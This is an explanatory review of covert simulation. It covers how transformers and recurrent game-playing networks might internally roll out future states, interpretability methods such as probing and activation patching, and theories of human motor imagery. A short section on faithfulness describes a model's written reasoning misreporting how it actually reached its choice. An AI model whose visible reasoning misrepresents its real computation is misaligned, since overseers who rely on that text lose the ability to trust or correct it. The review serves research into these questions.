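# Covert simulation in neural networks and whether visible reasoning reflects it

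## What would count as covert simulation in a neural network?

A system simulates covertly when it works through possible actions and their outcomes internally, without acting or writing the steps down. People seem to do this when they rehearse a dive while standing still on the board. According to one theory, they use an emulator, a brain circuit that predicts the sensory results of a movement and can run without the body moving. Whether artificial neural networks do anything similar is an empirical question. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. Training on examples sets those weights, so no programmer has written the procedure that the finished network follows. A network that plays a puzzle well, or ends a poem on the right rhyme, may have worked out what its moves would lead to, or it may have used a much simpler method.

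### How the networks compute

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. One run from input to scores is called a forward pass. The surrounding software uses the scores to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of a hundred tokens takes a hundred forward passes.

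Within a forward pass, each token position has its own vector, the residual stream, which passes up through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying network internals, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h$ is the residual stream and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has made its addition. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Since every layer adds to the stream and none replaces it, the stream works as a shared memory. At the bottom it holds little more than the identity of the current token, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's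 Claude models, and at the top a fixed matrix converts it into scores for the next token. Any covert simulation has to happen in between.

Information in a transformer moves up the layers and forward along the text. A result that first appears at layer 30 can feed layer 31, at the same position or a later one. It can reach layer 1 only if the network outputs it as a token, which then becomes input. The number of layers therefore limits how many sequential steps the network can take without writing.

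A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Writing it lets the model get around the limit set by its fixed number of layers, because each written step goes through all the layers again. Simulation is covert when it happens without such text. A model that writes "if I go right I reach the door" has done part of its simulation openly.

Recurrent networks are built differently. They keep a hidden state and feed it back through the same weights again and again. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, study one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For every move in the game the network runs its loop three times:

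$$s_{t,n} = f(i_t, s_{t,n-1}), \quad n = 1, 2, 3$$

Here $i_t$ encodes the board at time $t$ and $s$ is the hidden state. Imagining one move after another would require this kind of repeated computation, which applies one operation to its own last result. A standard transformer would have to spread this work over successive layers, each with its own weights.

### Rollouts and the four tests

A rollout is a sequence of imagined actions and the states they lead to, computed before the system takes any of the actions. It needs a transition model, something that maps a state and an action to the next state. Engineers sometimes build one as a separate component, but it can also form in the weights during training without anyone designing it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report finding part of a transition model in a Sokoban network.

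There is no agreed test for a rollout inside a network, but two existing definitions come close. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, separate systems that predict one step from simulators that compose such predictions into longer trajectories. They require of a simulator, among other things, that a change of action produce a stable and sensible change in the predicted future. The four tests below borrow from both and are a working standard, not an established definition. A process inside a network counts as a rollout if

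1. it represents a state that the system has not yet reached;
2. it derives that state from a candidate action, so that another action would give another state;
3. it chains more than one step, each prediction starting from the one before;
4. the result affects what the system then does.

The fourth test is open to dispute. Chu and colleagues treat use in decisions as a separate matter, and point out that a weather emulator can simulate without a planner. Inside a trained network, however, a predicted state that changes nothing is very hard to tell from a by-product of some other computation. Accuracy is deliberately not one of the tests, because someone who imagines a jump but misjudges the distance has still imagined it.

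A rollout that passes all four tests is covert if it takes place in the network's internal states, neither acted out nor written down.

### Five squares

Suppose an agent lives on a line of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It stands on square 2, 3 or 4. Food lies on square 1 or square 5, and the agent can see which. The three positions and two food locations make six possible situations, and in each the agent must go left or right.

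One version of the agent has a table with six entries. When it is standing on 3 and the food is on 5, it only looks up the entry for that situation, which is "right". Another version has no table, only a rule that "right" adds one to the square number and "left" subtracts one. Standing on 3, it applies "right" twice, getting 4 and then 5, and finds food there. Applying "left" twice gives 2 and then 1, which is empty, so it goes right.

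Both versions make the same move in all six situations, so we can't tell them apart by their moves, however many we record. Harder tests of behaviour help only up to a point. The table would fail on a longer line, but an agent that simply steps towards food would pass without deriving anything. Another popular test is to give an agent extra time to compute, and the Sokoban agent does solve more puzzles when it gets some. Bush and colleagues still asked whether such behaviour came from planning or from complicated learned rules of thumb, and examined the network's internals to find out.

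The two versions differ internally. Before its first move, the deriving agent should contain a representation of square 4, then one of square 5 that depends on it. Overwriting the 4 with a 2 should make the next square it derives 3. Overwriting the final 5 with a 1 should remove the preference for going right, because the rightward branch would then end on an empty square. The agent with the table has no intermediate squares to overwrite.

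Other mechanisms in the same small world are easy to mistake for a rollout. In a learned reflex, the sight of food on the right directly triggers the output "right". The table stores answers, and a stored answer can include a future state ("right, ending on 5") that the agent never derived from anything. An agent might also have an internal signal for "end up on 5" that pushes it to the right. This signal is a represented goal, because it concerns a state not yet reached and affects the choice, but the agent did not derive it from an action. The counterpart in a language model is a word that the model represents some time before writing it, which researchers study as latent planning.

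Now suppose the food is hidden and a sign says that it lies at the end away from the lamp. An agent that sees the lamp on the left and concludes that the food is on the right has made an unspoken inference. This inference can take several steps and determine which way the agent goes, even though none of the steps predicts what would happen if the agent moved.

Published claims about planning often rest only on evidence of a goal. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that most earlier work on language models looked for a goal but not for reasoning directed at one.

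Real models can also produce the same behaviour through different internal processes. Earlier research found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a line of verse ending in "grab it", represents candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" before it begins the next line. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on the same line. Gemma also produced a rhyme, "habit", but the internal features promoting that word mattered only at the last position, where the model had to produce it. The researchers concluded that Gemma had improvised.

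### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations, the numbers it computes during a run. To probe the five-square agent, researchers would record its activations in many runs, label each record with the square the agent occupied two moves later, train the probe on some of the records, and test it on the rest. High accuracy means that the information can be extracted from the activations. It can also mean that the probe is flexible enough to learn almost anything, so a careful study trains a second probe on random labels and, as Barez and colleagues recommend, reports the difference in accuracy between the two.

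Activation patching intervenes on a network by overwriting activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with three forward passes. "The Eiffel Tower is in" yields "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" yields "Rome". The third pass repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the location and the network uses it. Researchers repeat the swap over many layers and positions.

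Steering adds a direction $v$ to the activations, with a strength $\alpha$, and ablation removes one. In the simplest case the formulas are

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

where the second strips out of $h$ whatever lies along the direction $w$. If $w$ is the direction by which a probe recognises "square 4", and removing it changes the agent's move, then the agent was probably relying on it. Barez and colleagues attach a warning to each method. An ablation without effect does not prove that the information was idle, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. Successful steering shows causal influence, but the added vector may disturb several things at once and reach the expected output by a path the network never normally takes.

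### Information that is present but unused

Probes take little compute and produce striking results, but they are the easiest of these tools to over-interpret. The main weakness, according to Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), is that a probe's success doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe found. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its tokens far into the future, even though the model would need no plan.

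Ordinary text has some of the same predictability. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two reasons why a network's present state might reveal later words. In pre-caching, the network computes something now because later positions will need it. In breadcrumbs, the features that help predict the next token also happen to be informative about later ones. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, compared the two in Gemma 2. They removed features one at a time to measure how much each mattered for later predictions relative to the next one, then checked which features a linear predictor of tokens up to five ahead relied on. The features that mattered most for later predictions contributed less to the linear predictor than the others did, which favours breadcrumbs. The result covers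 short distances in one fairly small model, and the 2024 paper found that pre-caching became more important as models grew.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this more directly. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence introducing a new animal, and trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict which animal would appear. For Meta's Llama-3 8B, the probes reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 (1 is perfect) in all layers but the first. The researchers then replaced the activations at that position, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the probes had found the model's choice, the other animal should have appeared. It appeared in under 10% of cases for every model they patched, and the original animal mostly remained. The choice may have been spread over several positions, but the probes had clearly not located a plan that the researchers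 could transfer from one prompt to another.

A model may use only part of what a probe finds. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by splitting the activations into separate features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped between 13% and 27% of its true-or-false answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. A probe can also miss information that a model uses. In vision networks that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that patching activations in the middle layers changed the count, although probes could recover little from them. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network has no rollout.

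A probe can therefore help with the first of the four tests by showing that a future state is represented. The other three require interventions. Researchers can change the candidate action and check whether the predicted state changes. They can also overwrite an intermediate state and check whether the later states change accordingly, and then whether the choice does too.

### Faithfulness

Language models add a complication because they can also describe their own reasoning. Barez and colleagues distinguish plausible explanations, which seem reasonable to people, from faithful ones, which reflect the model's actual computation. A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it gives the factors and steps that produced the answer.

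Whether a network carries out covert simulation is a separate question from whether its written text reflects its internal computation. Suppose the five-square agent could write. The version with the table might write "right takes me to 4, then to 5, where the food is" and go right. That sentence would describe the squares correctly but misreport how the agent chose, since it only looked up its move. The deriving version might write only "right", even though it had run through all the squares internally. So a fluent description of looking ahead is not enough to show that a network simulates, and the text can be unfaithful even when there is a rollout in the activations.

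## How do theories of motor imagery explain action without movement?

Motor imagery is the mental rehearsal of a movement, as when a diver on the board imagines the dive. According to Hurst and Boe (2022), in *Imagining the way forward*, mental practice can supplement physical training for athletes, surgeons and stroke patients, although its effects vary widely between studies. Motor imagery also has the most detailed theories of any form of covert simulation, and some are detailed enough to implement.

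Marc Jeannerod, Germund Hesslow and Rick Grush each proposed a theory of motor imagery. In all three theories, imagining a movement engages the brain's motor system, but they differ on what turns a prepared movement into an imagined outcome.

### Jeannerod: an action held back

Jeannerod argued that every voluntary action begins with a covert stage. Before a hand reaches for a cup, the brain represents the goal, the plan, the motor program and the expected consequences. The same stage occurs in motor imagery, but the brain inhibits the movement that would normally follow. In *Neural simulation of action* (2001), he extended the idea to recognising tools, learning by observation and understanding other people's behaviour, all of which involve what he called subliminal activation of the motor system.

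If imagery uses the same motor system as real movement, something has to keep the body still. Hurst and Boe describe two mechanisms that Jeannerod considered. The brainstem or spinal cord might block the commands on their way down, or activity in the motor cortex might be too weak to reach the threshold for movement. Brain imaging gives some support for inhibition within the cortex. *The multisensory nature of human action imagery* (Krüger, Hegele and Rieger, 2022) describes a study in which the supplementary motor area strongly suppressed the primary motor cortex during imagery. The supplementary motor area helps prepare movements, and the primary motor cortex is the main source of commands to the muscles.

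Jeannerod included the consequences of an action in its covert stage, but he said little about how the brain works them out.

### Hesslow: a chain of associations

Hesslow's theory rests on three assumptions. The brain can activate its motor structures as it does in a normal action, but without causing movement. It can activate its sensory areas from within, much as an outside stimulus would. Finally, preparing an action can evoke the perception that usually follows it, through learned association.

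The third assumption makes longer simulations possible, because an imagined perception can prompt the next imagined action. In the Tower of London puzzle, a player moves balls between pouches to match a target pattern in as few moves as possible. On Hesslow's account, preparing a move evokes the sight of the new arrangement, which prompts the player to prepare another move. No inner operator has to run the process or judge the result, since an imagined outcome can arouse the same learned emotions as a real one.

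Hesslow applied this to an experiment by Tolman and Gleitman. They let rats explore a T-shaped maze with food at both ends, in a dark box on the left and a light box on the right. Then they gave the rats electric shocks in a separate dark chamber. Back in the maze, the rats went right, even though turning left had only ever led to food. Hesslow proposed that when a rat began to prepare the left turn, this evoked the sight of the dark box, and the resulting fear stopped the turn.

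A rat that does this predicts a future state from a candidate action and changes its choice as a result, but it looks only one step ahead. Hesslow conceded that his third assumption had less specific evidence than the other two, but it is the only one that supplies a transition model, linking actions to their predicted results. Without that link, a brain might prepare movements and call up images independently of each other.

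### Grush: a model of the body

*The emulation theory of representation* (Grush, 2004) proposes that the brain has a separate component, the emulator, that links actions to their outcomes. The emulator is a transition model of the body. In ordinary movement, signals from the limbs reach the brain late, so a controller that waited for them would always be correcting a position the arm had already left. To get around this delay, the brain sends a copy of each muscle command, called the efference copy, to the emulator, which predicts what the senses are about to register.

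Grush describes the arrangement as a Kalman filter, an engineering method for tracking something through unreliable measurements. The body and its senses behave as follows:

$$r_t = V r_{t-1} + e_t + n_t, \qquad S_t = O r_t + m_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the state of the body at time $t$, a list of quantities such as joint angles. The matrix $V$ describes how the state would change on its own over one time step, $e_t$ is the effect of the motor command, and $n_t$ is any unpredictable disturbance. $S_t$ is the sensory signal. The matrix $O$ converts a bodily state into what perfect senses would register, and $m_t$ is sensory noise.

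The brain has no direct access to $r_t$, so it keeps an estimate, $\hat r_t$, and updates it in two stages:

$$r'_t = V \hat r_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad \hat r_t = r'_t + K\,(S_t - O r'_t)$$

The first equation predicts the new state, $r'_t$, from the previous estimate and the command. The second compares the sensory signal with the one this prediction implies, and corrects the prediction by a fraction of the difference. The gain $K$ sets that fraction and converts the difference from sensory to bodily terms. Grush compares this to a ship's crew, who project the ship's position from its speed and heading and then adjust it using bearings on landmarks. If the bearings are poor, the crew should trust the projection more, which corresponds to a low gain.

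In Grush's account, motor imagery requires the brain to keep the command from reaching the muscles and to set the gain so that the senses have no effect. The emulator then runs on efference copies alone.

Suppose, for example, that the state is just the position of a hand along a line, in centimetres, so that $V$ and $O$ are both 1, and that the senses are free of noise. The emulator has learned that each command moves the hand 10 cm, but the arm is tired and moves it only 9 cm.

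| Commands so far | Real hand, if it moves | Estimate during movement, gain 0.5 | Imagined position, gain 0 | Imagined position, gain left at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 18 | 18.75 | 20 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27 | 27.9 | 30 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 36 | 36.9 | 40 | 9.4 |

During real movement, the estimate after the first command is $10 + 0.5 \times (9 - 10) = 9.5$. Sensory feedback keeps correcting the estimate, so its error never exceeds 1 cm. With the gain at zero, the error grows by 1 cm with every command, so after four commands the imagined hand is 4 cm beyond where the real one would have been. Random disturbances partly cancel out, so the error they cause typically grows with the square root of the number of steps. The last column shows why the gain has to be zero during imagery. The real hand is still at 0, so if the gain stayed at 0.5, sensory feedback would keep pulling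 the imagined hand back and it would never get past 10 cm.

Errors do seem to build up this way in people. In an experiment by Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan, which Grush uses as his main example, participants moved a hand they could not see and then estimated its position. They overestimated how far it had gone, and the overestimate grew as the movement lengthened from half a second to about one second, then shrank in longer movements. The researchers proposed that early estimates rest on uncorrected predictions, whose errors compound until feedback arrives. They argued that neither the senses alone nor prediction alone could produce this pattern. Because the experiment tested actual movement, it is only indirect evidence about imagery.

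Grush leaves open how an emulator produces its predictions. It might be an "articulated" model, with parts that correspond to joint angles and muscle tensions and interact as those do. It might also be a large lookup table of past commands and their results. Such a table could still support simulation, because each entry would pair a state and a command with the next state, and a system can chain these entries into a rollout it has never stored as a whole. The five-square agent's table instead paired situations directly with moves, so the agent could use it to act without simulating anything.

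### Why motor activity is not enough

Grush accepts Jeannerod's evidence that motor areas are active in imagery but denies that this activity is enough to produce it. He compares imagery to a pilot in a flight simulator. The pilot's hand and foot movements change the instrument readings and the view only because the simulator computes those changes, and the same movements in an empty room would have no such effect. As Grush reads it, Jeannerod's theory has no equivalent of the simulator, though he allows that some of its defenders may have meant to include one.

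Grush argues that a motor plan is a series of muscle tensions or joint angles, whereas motor imagery consists of sensations, such as the feeling of an arm swinging forward, so something has to convert the plan into sensations. In real movement the body does this, and the only candidate Grush sees for imagery is an emulator of the body.

Grush's most striking evidence comes from people who feel a phantom limb after an amputation. Some can move the phantom at will. Others feel it as frozen, and their limb was often paralyzed for a period before they lost it. Grush suggests that during the paralysis every command to move the limb led to the same sensation, and that the emulator learned this. He argues that these patients can still form the plan, because they know exactly which movement they cannot make. A plan can therefore exist without the sensations that would make it an imagined movement.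 The pattern has exceptions, and Grush's source for it was a personal communication from the neurologist Vilayanur Ramachandran, so it serves more as an illustration of the theory than as a test.

In a second example, imagining a twist of the letter "b" presumably takes the same motor command as imagining a twist of the letter "d", but the results look different. The outcome depends on the state the brain applies the command to, so a network that represents only a candidate move has not yet simulated anything.

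### What imagined and real movements have in common

Much of the behavioural evidence concerns timing. Decety and colleagues had people walk blindfolded to familiar places and time themselves with a stopwatch, from when they set off to when they believed they had arrived. The participants later imagined the same walks, and each person's imagined times closely matched the real ones.

Imagined movements also obey Fitts's law, which gives the time $T$ that a person needs to move quickly to a target of width $W$ at distance $D$:

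$$T = a + b \log_2 \frac{2D}{W}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the person and the task. Doubling the distance or halving the width adds $b$ to the time. Cayol and Nazir (2020) report in *Why Language Processing Recruits Modality Specific Brain Regions* that the law applies equally to real and imagined actions. Heart and breathing rates also rise with the speed of an imagined run on a treadmill, according to *Does Motor Simulation Theory Explain the Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying Motor Imagery?*, O’Shea and Moran's (2017) critical review of Jeannerod's theory.

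O'Shea and Moran note that imagined and real durations diverge in complex tasks, in tasks that need both hands and when the person carries extra weight. Experts' durations match more closely than novices', but even expert musicians' durations diverge on a difficult two-handed task. A matching duration also shows only the total time, which someone could reproduce by remembering how long the walk usually takes, just as the five-square agent's moves could come from a table. Memory is a less plausible explanation when imagined movements follow Fitts's law, since few people could state the law, but people might learn its effects from a lifetime of reaching for things, without any simulation.

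Brain imaging shows that imagery and execution partly overlap. Both involve the premotor cortex, supplementary motor area, parts of the parietal cortex, cerebellum and basal ganglia, but the active parts differ within several of these regions. In the cerebellum, for instance, activity is strongest towards the back during imagery and towards the front during movement. Two meta-analyses that Hurst and Boe cite found no consistent activity in the primary motor cortex during imagery. Grush takes this area's usual inactivity to mean that the efference copy branches off just before it. Cayol and Nazir describe studies that compared fine patterns of activity during real and imagined actions. The overall patterns differed, but they were similar in the superior parietal lobule and the dorsal premotor cortex, two regions that motor-control researchers associate with emulators.

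Activity in a region does not prove that imagery depends on it, just as a successful probe does not prove that a network uses the information the probe decodes. Transcranial magnetic stimulation, which can excite or inhibit a patch of cortex through the skull, is closer to ablating part of a network. Hurst and Boe report mixed results. Stimulating the primary motor cortex produced stronger responses in a muscle while people imagined using it, so the area was active to some extent, but inhibiting the area did not impair imagery. Inhibiting the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is involved in attention and control, impaired imagery but not movement. The inhibition results are hard to reconcile with the idea that imagery is just action without the last step.

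A better test for an emulator uses touch. The brain dampens sensations that its own movements cause, presumably because it has predicted them. In 2017 O'Shea and Moran proposed checking whether imagined movements have the same effect, and said that a positive result would suggest that imagery simulates sensory information too. Krüger and colleagues report that Kilteni and colleagues later found that imagining an action weakened the felt touch just as performing it did. Of all these findings, this one bears most directly on the second test for a rollout, because imagining a particular movement affected a sensation that only that movement would cause. However, it covers a single step and does not show that people chain such predictions.

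### Objections and rival accounts

O'Shea and Moran's main criticism of Jeannerod's theory is that its key term, "simulation", explains too little. Simulation is supposed to plan, monitor and inhibit an imagined action, but the theory does not explain how, beyond the claim that the motor system operates offline. The brain activity shared by imagined and executed actions cannot supply this explanation, because emulation theory and theories on which imagery re-enacts stored experience also predict it.

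O'Shea and Moran also ask how an imagined action stops. Jeannerod held that the brain keeps a representation of the goal active until the action achieves it. An imagined action never achieves its goal, so the process should continue indefinitely. O'Shea and Moran suggest that emulation could solve this problem, because simulated feedback can register that the imagined hand has reached the imagined cup. A re-enacted memory would end where the memory ends. They find no clear stopping point for Hesslow's chain of associations.

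If the brain assembles imagined actions from general elements, as Jeannerod thought, people should be able to learn a completely new movement by imagining it. Some studies find that they can, but others find no learning without physical experience. In Grush's theory, prior experience matters because an emulator has to learn how the body responds before it can predict those responses. The theory also implies, as Hurst and Boe point out, that a person who practises mentally with an inaccurate emulator would rehearse wrong results and could get worse.

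Hurst and Boe compare the theories of Jeannerod and Grush with three newer ones. In the motor-cognitive model of Glover and Baran, imagery and action share the planning stage but differ afterwards. Without incoming sensations, a person has to build and monitor the image using attention and memory. Glover and Baran tested this by having people count backwards during both real and imagined reaches. The counting disturbed the timing of imagined reaches far more than that of real ones, which is hard to reconcile with any theory that equates the two processes.

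Frank and Schack's perceptual-cognitive model assumes that people store units, each pairing a simple action, such as bending the elbow, with how it looks and feels. In this model, imagery is the experience of retrieving these units and arranging them into a plan. As support, they note that physical practice improves performance more than imagery does, but that imagery leaves people with a mental organisation of the movement that is more like an expert's.

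Bach and colleagues reverse the usual order in their effects imagery model. A person first imagines the desired effect, such as holding the cup, and this image calls up a motor plan by association. They cite a study in which people with phantom limbs either imagined moving the missing limb or tried to move it. Neither produced movement or feedback, but activity in the motor cortex and cerebellum differed between the two, so imagining a movement is evidently different from trying and failing to make one.

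In this model, the image that starts an action represents a goal and is not a rollout. Krüger and colleagues object that a theory based on effects has trouble explaining why a person's current posture influences imagery, and why people imagine the whole course of an action, not just its end. Bach and colleagues partly answer this by allowing for a second, slower form of imagery that follows the plan and fills in such details. With this addition, their account comes close to Hesslow's, in which associations supply the consequences.

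The experiments so far do not single out one theory, and several of the proposed mechanisms could operate together. Hurst and Boe suggest combining Grush's emulator, which would predict how well a plan works, with Frank and Schack's reorganisation, which would make a good plan easier to retrieve.

### Do people's reports track their simulations?

Research on imagery relies on self-reports. Decety's participants timed their imagined walks themselves with stopwatches, and there was no other record of when they arrived. It would therefore be useful to know whether people can tell when they are simulating.

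People with aphantasia report that they cannot form visual images at will. Luo, Gao and Deng (2025) point out in *Rethinking the Simulation vs. Rendering Dichotomy* that many of them still do well on tasks that supposedly require such images. One is mental rotation, which researchers have since also given to language models. A participant sees two shapes at different angles and decides whether they match or are mirror images. People generally take longer when the angle between the shapes is greater, as though they were turning one in their minds. People with aphantasia often perform about as well as everyone else.

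Some researchers conclude that aphantasia spares spatial imagery, a separate ability to represent positions and shapes without picturing them. Grush's theory allows for this. He distinguishes an emulator of visual input from an emulator of the objects around a person, and the second yields a picture only if the brain then computes how the objects would look. Other researchers think that people with aphantasia have unconscious visual images. Luo and colleagues argue that the detailed representations are intact but that the later step that would make them conscious fails. They cite a study of 12 people who acquired aphantasia through brain damage. In every case the damage affected regions connected to the left fusiform gyrus, an area involved in visual imagery, and there was no significant damage in the prefrontal areas that Luo and colleagues believe monitor such representations.

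However, people with equal scores may have used different methods. A person might solve a rotation task by comparing features of the two shapes one at a time. "I don't picture anything" would then be an accurate report from someone who isn't simulating a rotation. If the person does rotate the shape without experiencing it, the same report describes the experience accurately but omits the process that produced the answer. Someone who does picture the rotation could also be wrong to credit the image with solving the task, since Luo and colleagues note that the conscious image in ordinary mental rotation may be a by-product. Research that could separate these cases is still under way. ANR's *Exploring the neural and functional fingerprints of covert actions* (2025), a project summary from the French national research agency, proposes to study covert actions "through the lens of phantasia" and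 says that researchers still confuse imagery with related states such as movement preparation.

### Networks built to simulate

Researchers can test the proposed mechanism by building it in an artificial network. Grush's example is Murphy, a robot arm that Bartlett Mel described in 1988. A camera fed a picture of the arm, the target and any obstacles into a grid of 64 by 64 units. Each unit also received signals from its neighbours and a copy of the motor command. As the arm moved, the grid learned to predict the next picture from the current one and the command. Murphy could then disconnect the camera and the arm, move the image of the arm, back up whenever the image hit an obstacle, and finally carry out the successful path with the real arm in one go. This process meets all four tests for a rollout because Mel designed the system to work that way.

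Nunley (2026), in *Neural Fields as World Models*, builds a more brain-like emulator and connects it explicitly with Grush's theory. A neural field is a sheet of units laid out like the visual scene, in which each point influences only the points near it. Its activity $h$ changes by

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \frac{\Delta t}{\tau}\left(-h_t + w * \mathrm{ReLU}(h_t) + W_{\mathrm{in}} * I_t\right)$$

Inside the brackets, $-h_t$ makes activity fade, the second term adds activity from neighbouring points, and the third adds the visual input $I_t$. The symbol $*$ means the network applies the same small set of learned weights, $w$ or $W_{\mathrm{in}}$, at every point. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and $\Delta t/\tau$ sets the speed of change. The field consists of several such maps, and motor commands multiply the activity in some of them.

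The network receives visual input for three frames and then runs without it, which corresponds to setting the gain in Grush's filter to zero. In the first experiment, it predicted the flight of a ball. Nunley compared it with a more conventional network that compresses each image into a list of 32 numbers and predicts how those change. The predicted ball jumped more than three pixels between frames in 15.4% of the conventional network's sequences and in none of the neural field's. Errors still accumulate in the field, but as a gradual drift, because activity can spread only to neighbouring points.

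The second experiment tested whether such predictions were good enough to practise on. Nunley froze the emulator and used it to train a separate network, the policy, to catch a falling ball with a simulated two-jointed arm. In the real physics environment, policies trained in the emulator caught 81.5% of the balls, compared with 46.0% for those trained in the conventional network and 89.0% for those trained directly on the real physics. The practice relied partly on real experience, because the component that determined whether an imagined catch had succeeded was trained on real trajectories. The comparison covers only one alternative design and simple two-dimensional scenes.

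The result is closer to mental practice than to deliberation. Imagined trajectories shape the policy's weights during training, but when a ball falls, the policy responds to its current visual input without comparing possible futures. The system meets the fourth test, that a rollout affects what the system then does, only through learning.

In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) built an agent that deliberates before it acts. They first had 94 people play an online maze game on a 4-by-4 grid. In each 20-second round, the player had to find a hidden reward and then return to it as often as possible from random starting points. Players thought longer before the first move of each return trip, and also when they were further from the goal.

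The agent played the same game with a recurrent network of 100 units. At every step it could move, which took 400 milliseconds of the round, or perform a rollout, which took 120 milliseconds. In a rollout it simulated up to eight moves, using a learned transition model to predict where each would lead. It then received the simulated moves as an extra input, along with a signal indicating whether they had reached the goal. After training, it chose a rollout on about 30% of steps.

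Jensen and colleagues then forced the agent to perform a set number of rollouts before a return trip. The more it performed, up to at least 15, the fewer moves it needed afterwards. When they cut off the information coming back from the rollouts, leaving only the extra computing time, most of the benefit disappeared. The content of the simulation was also changing the agent's choice, since a rollout that reached the goal made the agent more likely to take the first move it had imagined, and one that did not reach the goal made it less likely to.

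The evidence that the agent resembles people is weaker than this causal evidence. The agent's tendency to perform a rollout correlated with human thinking time in the same situations at only 0.186, and at 0.070 after the researchers controlled for distance to the goal. Distance alone correlated with thinking time at 0.272. The agent reproduces the broad pattern of when people stop to think, but its rollouts account for little of the variation in how long people think.

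Recordings from rats give the comparison some biological support. While a rat rests in a maze, cells in its hippocampus sometimes fire in a sequence that traces a path it could take, which is called replay. Jensen and colleagues reanalysed recordings from 37 sessions and found that replayed paths tended to avoid walls, even though the layout changed between sessions. The rat's next move also matched the first replayed move more often when the replay reached the goal than when it didn't. The researchers could not intervene on the replays to test whether they influenced the rats' choices, and the rats may already have been inclined to go that way.

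In people, magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, has provided similar evidence. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* describes one such study, which it uses to test a later agent. Participants learned a ring of nine objects and then considered offers of trips around it. Each offer specified a starting object, a feature that earned points and a feature that ended the trip, so its value depended on the objects passed along the way. As participants considered an offer, their brain activity reflected a step-by-step passage through the ring. This comes closer to showing a multi-step rollout than the timing of imagined walks does, because the researchers tracked the intermediate states themselves.

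Jensen and colleagues' agent had to learn when a rollout was worth the time, but the researchers had built in the option to run one, the loop that chained the predictions, and the channel that carried the result back. They could therefore read each imagined path directly. A network trained only to choose good moves, like the one that plays Sokoban, has none of these parts built in.

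## Do game-playing networks work out future moves internally?

In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In chess, a player who sacrifices a piece needs to know what will follow. Good play in both games seems to require looking ahead. Researchers have studied one network for each game to find out whether it works out future moves internally.

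### The Sokoban network

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the recurrent Sokoban network, DRC(3,3). DRC stands for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, and the numbers mean that the network has three layers and runs them three times per move, with each run called a "tick". Information can therefore pass through nine layers of computation before the agent moves.

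The network's hidden state has the same layout as the board. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, for a total of 96, and each channel holds one number for every square. At each tick, a layer updates the value on a square mainly from the values on that square and the eight around it, using small grids of weights called kernels. It applies the same kernels at every square.

Guez and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of levels it had not been trained on. Another network, with a built-in component for simulating 15 steps ahead, solved 84%.

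Guez and colleagues argued from its behaviour that DRC(3,3) plans. It coped with new levels, learned from relatively little data, and solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that six extra "thinking steps", in which the network ran but the agent stood still, raised the solve rate by 4.7%. (Their later paper attributes the same gain to showing the network its first board ten times.) In levels that the network solved only with the thinking steps, it otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

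Early in a level, the agent also often walks in a circle without touching a box, although each step reduces its reward. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent stand still whenever it was about to start such a circle, for as many steps as the circle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then took the same route as it had after circling, for at least 30 steps. The circling evidently did little except give the agent more time to compute.

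Probes gave a first idea of how the network uses this time. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. Over 15 extra ticks, these routes came to match the agent's later moves more closely. A similar probe in the 2024 study predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

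### How the network builds a route

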